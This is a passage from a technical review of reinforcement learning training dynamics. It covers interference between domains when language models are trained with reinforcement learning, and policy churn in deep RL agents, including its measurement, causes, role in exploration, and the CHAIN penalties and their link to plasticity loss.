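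The study also compared the mixed model with the mathematics specialist on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using 64 attempts at each. The text reports 16 gains, 11 losses and 3 ties, but the results table shows 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. In the table, the largest gains are on problems that the specialist solved less than half the time, including one that rose from 5% to 55%. All nine losses are on problems that the specialist solved at least 81% of the time. Winner-take-all learning would tend to produce the opposite pattern, though low scores have more room to rise and high scores have more room to fall.

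The model's starting point may explain why its results differ from those of the hard-problem experiments. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on 14 million worked examples, which raised its AIME 2025 score from 6% to 51%. At such success rates, most domains provide a usable signal from the start and coupling is weak. The one clear loss was in the mixed model's ability to judge whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. Its average score on this fell from 83% before reinforcement learning to 58% after it.

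Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found more interference, and it depended on the order of training. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on chat and mathematics in both orders. Training on mathematics second badly damaged chat ability, while training on chat second did less damage to mathematics. Starting with mathematics also limited how well the model later learned chat, where it ended 9.6 points below a chat specialist. When chat came first, the model ended only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist on mathematics. They link this to exploration, since mathematics training made the model's output less random and chat training made it more random.

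Mixing the two domains in each batch also produced a model that did worse than the specialists, and the domains' gradients often conflicted. Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery separately to each module of the network. Compared with plain mixing, this raised the average score across all their benchmarks from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Gradients for the whole network can hide such conflicts. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on a mix of code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. The cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, while individual modules showed consistent conflict or agreement. In a separate run, they trained on the four domains one at a time, in the order listed. The mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 during the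 last two stages, but a short return to mathematics brought it back to 66.0, a quick recovery unlike the bandit's long plateaus.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for interference to fade during training. The average size of the advantage cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. As the model masters a problem, $p$ approaches 1, so the updates from that problem shrink and do less harm to other problems. But the limit is also zero at $p=0$, so the signal from a neglected problem can be just as small, as happens near the bandit's corners.

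### Separating interference from coupling

None of these language-model experiments removes interference and coupling separately. Gradient surgery reduces interference while the model continues to learn from its own rollouts, and solution prefixes reduce coupling while all problems share one network. Both methods help, but researchers used them on different models and tasks. Two papers from 2026 also cite ray interference. *IsoCompute Playbook* is about the use of computing power for rollouts, and *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* is about why training for pass@k can lower pass@1.

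Differences in difficulty between tasks may also explain some plateaus in mixed training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents a theory in which large gaps in difficulty lead to long delays followed by sudden improvement, while moderate gaps lead to smoother progress.

A direct test would combine the two control experiments that Schaul and colleagues suggested. The model would use either shared or separate parameters for easy and hard problems, and would learn either from its own rollouts or from a fixed set of correct solutions. If ray interference causes progress on the hard problems to stall, the stall should be longest when the model has shared parameters and learns from its own rollouts.

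## Policy churn: its size, causes and effects

Shared parameters also make policy churn possible. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues introduced this term for the rapid change of an agent's greedy policy during training. They called it churn because much of the change may be unnecessary for improvement.

### Measuring policy change

The policy change in a state $s$ is the share of action probability that moves when a new policy replaces an old one:

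$$W(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_{\text{new}}(a) - p_{\text{old}}(a)\right|$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action $a$ in that state. The factor of one half corrects for counting moved probability twice, once at the action that loses it and once at the action that gains it. The overall policy change is the average of $W$ over states, usually those the agent meets in training.

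Suppose an agent with a greedy policy faces ten equally common states, and an update changes the action it chooses in one of them. $W$ is 1 in that state and 0 in the other nine, so the average is 0.1. The average is also 0.1 if a stochastic policy goes left with probability 0.7 in all ten states and an update lowers this to 0.6, because $W$ is then 0.1 in each state.

The target network makes churn easy to measure. One update after the current network is copied to the target network, the two differ by only that update. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks' greedy actions at these moments, using states from the replay buffer. They tested two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. DoubleDQN, a more robust version of DQN, changed its greedy action in about 9% of states per update. R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory of earlier frames, changed it in about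 6%.

DoubleDQN makes about 10 million updates in a run. Each update changes the greedy action in roughly 10% of states, so the greedy action in the average state changes about a million times. Much of this happens when there is little left to learn. In *Pong*, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had levelled off at what was arguably the best possible.

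Few people in the field expected policy churn to be so large. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000, but the measured figure is about 1.

Other kinds of learning involve far less change. Policy iteration, an algorithm that uses a table and knows the rules of the environment, solved a small grid world with fewer than two switches per state in total. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so an average update changed the labels of about 0.1% to 1% of images.

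On Atari, the share of states in which R2D2's policy differs from its later versions generally levels off at between 20% and 60%, and is not much larger after 100 updates than after 20. If every state had an independent 6% chance of switching at each update, about 71% of states would have switched at least once after 20 updates, and nearly all after 100. With 18 actions to choose from, few would have switched back by chance. Schaul and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that churn affects only some states. But the difference would also level off, at about 50%, if every state kept switching between the same two actions.

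### Suspected causes

The two agents differ in their networks, optimisers, batch sizes and replay methods, so none of these specific choices seems essential to churn. Schaul and colleagues then tested several possible causes separately.

Redundant actions do not seem to cause the churn. In *Pong*, only moving up, moving down and staying still matter, but R2D2 chooses among all 18 joystick actions. If redundancy caused the churn, most switches would be between actions with the same effect. The researchers recorded which actions replaced which and found no such pattern, even when they gave the agent three copies of every action, 54 in all.

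Small action gaps contribute to policy churn. In the two-state example from the background section, a gap of 0.05 was small enough for one update to reverse. Advantage Learning, a variant of Q-learning, widens the gaps by lowering the values of all actions except the best one. It reduced churn substantially in the five games where Schaul and colleagues tried it. However, small gaps alone don't explain why a single update changes so many values enough to reverse them.

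To test whether shifting data cause churn, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then froze a copy of its policy. The copy generated all further data, while the original network kept learning from that data without influencing it. Churn stayed high. They then replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns observed after each action, which turned the task into supervised learning on a fixed distribution of data. Churn remained at a similar level, so neither shifting data nor shifting targets are its main cause.

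Network depth affected churn the most. After 50 million frames, the researchers froze all but the last one to four layers. Churn was higher when more layers could change, and it dropped sharply when only the last layer could, in which case the values are a linear function of fixed features.

*Catch*, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, has few enough states to compute the best policy exactly. Value iteration, a table-based algorithm, found it in ten steps with a total policy change of 0.09. Schaul and colleagues then moved towards DQN in stages: Q-learning with a table, with a shallow network, with a deeper network, and finally with replay, minibatches and a modern optimiser. Of these factors, function approximation was by far the most strongly associated with churn.

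An older theory, policy oscillation, attributes endless policy changes to function approximators that are too limited to represent the right values. Schaul and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation for churn because larger networks churned more. Deeper networks did churn more, but the results for width are mixed. In *Catch*, widening the network increased churn in the DQN-like agent but reduced it in the simpler agent, whose network had the same depth.

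Under special conditions, the policy can churn even when the value estimates are stored in a table. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and their estimates start at 0 and 0.05. If the agent updates them in turn with a step size of 0.1, the estimates become 0.10 and 0.05, then 0.10 and 0.145, then 0.19 and 0.145. The greedy action switches with every update, although the two actions are equally good.

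Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn in deep reinforcement learning mainly requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network in which each update can affect every state and action. The noise can come from small batches, large step sizes or unreliable targets. The network spreads the effects of this noise to other states, and the greedy action switches wherever the values move by more than the gap between the top two actions.

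The evidence that the network contributes to churn is stronger than the evidence that noise does. The experiments removed some sources of noise but never all of them at once. R2D2's batches contain 80 times as many transitions as DoubleDQN's, yet its churn was only about a third lower. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because R2D2's transitions come in sequences of similar frames and the agents differ in many other ways.

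### Policies of equal value

An agent can change its preferred action a million times and still play well if many policies are equally good. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies with the same value in every state a null space. For example, a falling character may not respond to the joystick, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. In the second case, going up first and going left first have equal value without being redundant, because their immediate effects differ but they lead to the same return.

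*Catch* provides direct evidence because the researchers could calculate where the choice of action mattered. After the agent learned to play perfectly, churn became concentrated in states where several actions were equally good, such as those with the ball still high above the paddle, and switches became increasingly rare in states where only some actions were right. The true values in Atari games are unknown, so the same explanation for *Pong* is plausible but less certain.

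Policy churn also affects algorithms that learn from multi-step sequences of older data. Some of them cut a sequence short where the current policy would have acted differently. Because churn is so high, this can discard much data that is only a few updates old, even though the new action may be no better than the old one. Schaul and colleagues suggest ignoring switches between actions of similar value.

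### Churn as exploration

An agent that follows a single greedy policy sees very little of an Atari game, because the game is almost deterministic. But DoubleDQN updates its network after every four decisions, so it rarely follows the same policy for long. To test whether these policy changes provide useful exploration, Schaul and colleagues had the agent act with either its current network or its target network, and take random actions either 1% of the time or never. The target network stays the same for 7,500 updates, so acting with it removes most of the churn from behaviour while learning goes on as usual.

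| | Acting with the current network | Acting with the target network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% random actions | normal performance | worse in some games |
| No random actions | still good in many games | collapse in most games |

Churn can therefore replace random actions as a source of exploration in many games. A changed policy can keep the agent on a different course for several steps, whereas the next greedy action often undoes a single random action. Churn probably favours actions that the agent rates as nearly best, which helps where a random move could be fatal. It may help less where the agent is stuck and needs to try an action it rates as poor.

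The result has important limits. All the DoubleDQN runs began with many random actions, which the researchers phased out over the first 2% of training, so no run relied on churn from the start. R2D2 had no such phase, and without random actions it did worse in about half of the games. It also made only 40,000 updates per run, so it acted with far fewer policies than DoubleDQN.

Far less churn than normal is enough for exploration. DoubleDQN kept most of the exploration benefit when the researchers gave it a separate network for acting and refreshed that network only once every few hundred to about 1,000 updates. Advantage Learning has less churn than ordinary double Q-learning, but it also trained successfully without random actions and performed better.

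Schaul and colleagues speculate, without evidence, that engineers may have unknowingly selected for churn by keeping agent designs that happened to explore well.

### How churn can compound

Later work treats churn mainly as a problem. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more broadly, as any change in a network's output for inputs outside the training batch. If an update with step size $\alpha$ trains on action $a$ in state $s$, the value of another action $\bar a$ in another state $\bar s$ changes by approximately

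$$\alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

where $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error. The product of the two gradients measures how much the values depend on the same parameters. In the background example, going left in A and going left in B share only the term $b$, so this product is 1. With an error of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives the fall of 0.1 in B.

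Accidental changes in the values may alter which actions the agent prefers. The new preferences then change the targets for the next value update, which causes more accidental changes. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. They derive the terms by which churn biases later updates, but leave a full theory of the long-term effect to future work.

The effect should be strongest in actor-critic agents, which train a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) side by side. Schaul and colleagues found comparable policy change in preliminary tests of one such agent, IMPALA, on Atari games, although it fell to zero as they reduced the step size to zero. Tang and Berseth measured churn in three others (PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated robots. TD3 and SAC churned less than DoubleDQN did on simplified Atari games, possibly because their actor and critic are separate networks or because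 robot movement is smoother.

Churn can also defeat a safeguard in PPO, which discourages each round of updates from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. PPO applies this safeguard only to the states in the current batch, so the probabilities in other states can drift beyond the limit.

### Penalising unwanted changes

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for churn to the usual training objective. At each update, the agent draws a training batch and a separate reference batch from its stored data. It calculates the normal loss $L$ on the training batch. For the reference batch, it compares the network's current values with those from one update earlier, and adds the average squared difference, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

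$$L + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Q_{\text{now}}(s_i,a_i) - Q_{\text{before}}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of state-action pairs in the reference batch. The agent then updates its parameters to reduce the total. The penalty uses the previous change as a substitute for the change this update will cause, because the new parameters don't exist yet. A similar penalty on action probabilities reduces churn in a policy network.

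CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores on the simplified Atari games. The gains were also large for PPO with bigger networks, which tend to churn more. The table shows average scores on three simulated robots after 10 million steps, over six runs.

| Robot | PPO, standard network | PPO, four times wider | PPO, four times wider, with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
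| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

The benefits were smaller for TD3 and SAC. Penalising policy changes often helped, but penalising value changes made little difference. Using both penalties did not reliably produce a larger gain.

Tang and Berseth argue that slower learning can't solve the problem, but their results support this only for TD3. Halving its step size lowered its score on Walker2d from 4,059 to 2,775. For DoubleDQN, the same change raised the score in both games they tested, from 15.1 to 19.3 in *Asterix* and from 49.2 to 55.8 in *Freeway*.

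### Loss of plasticity

Churn may also have a slower effect. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning when its data or task changes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, identify its loss as one reason why training on shifting data is unstable. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, connect this loss to churn through a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the product of the network's gradients for two inputs:

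$$N(i,j) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

With a table, only the diagonal entries are non-zero, because an update for one input leaves the others alone. In the two-state example, the matrix for going left in A and in B is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An update to one state's value changes the other's by half as much, so the agent can still learn different values for the two. If the gradients became identical, all four entries of the matrix would be 2 and its rank would fall from 2 to 1. Every update would then change both values equally, and the agent could no longer learn that left is good in one state and bad in the other.

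Tang and colleagues argue that as a network trains on a series of tasks, its gradients for different inputs become more alike, the rank falls and churn grows, which makes the next task harder to learn. They measured the falling rank and growing churn in a PPO agent on *Starpilot*, one of the ProcGen games. The rank stayed high when they used C-CHAIN, a continual version of CHAIN.

They then tested C-CHAIN on all 16 ProcGen games, using a sequence of five levels in each. The average scores summed to 101.8 for C-CHAIN and 55.0 for plain PPO, and C-CHAIN had the best score of eight continual methods in 14 games. An agent that started afresh on every level reached only 70.8. Tang and colleagues attribute C-CHAIN's lead over this agent to plasticity loss within each level, which a fresh start doesn't prevent. C-CHAIN may also have benefited from skills learned on earlier levels. In a sequence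 of three simplified Atari games, it raised DoubleDQN's average score from 22.0 to 29.5.

C-CHAIN did less well in supervised learning on changing versions of the handwritten-digit task. It did better than ordinary training but worse than two simpler methods that keep the network's weights small or close to their starting values. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn accumulates more in reinforcement learning because of the chain effect.

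Plasticity loss may have causes other than churn. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface loses most of its useful directions of curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective. They also relate this collapse to the neural tangent kernel, so the two accounts may overlap. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* accepts the link with churn but, instead of a penalty, proposes adding layers that each mix a fixed pathway with a learnable one.

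### Whether churn helps or harms

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. In the exploration tests, Schaul and colleagues changed which network chose the actions, but the learning network kept churning. CHAIN reduces churn during learning, but its agents still explore in other ways. In Tang and Berseth's tests on simplified Atari games, DoubleDQN took random actions 10% of the time, ten times as often as in Schaul and colleagues' churn experiments. PPO samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it explores even if its policy stays the same.

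Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN on fixed datasets, where the agent collects no data and so doesn't explore. Penalising policy churn raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, for example from 42 to 50 in one of the large mazes. Many of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that churn does some harm apart from its effect on exploration.

Reducing churn too much may also hurt learning. In *MountainCar*, a task that needs more exploration, C-CHAIN learned slowly at first, though it ended with the best average score. Tang and colleagues suggest that the penalty may slow the spread of exploratory behaviour to other states. A more direct test would apply CHAIN to agents that take no random actions. If their scores fell, the penalty would be removing churn that the agents need.

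Tang and colleagues propose reducing churn in language models as future work, particularly in training on human feedback. The falling log-probabilities that Nguyen and colleagues measured are churn in Tang and Berseth's broader sense because they are changes in a model's outputs for problems outside the training batch. A language model that samples its answers can also explore without churn, so the case for keeping churn may be weaker there than in a greedy Atari agent.
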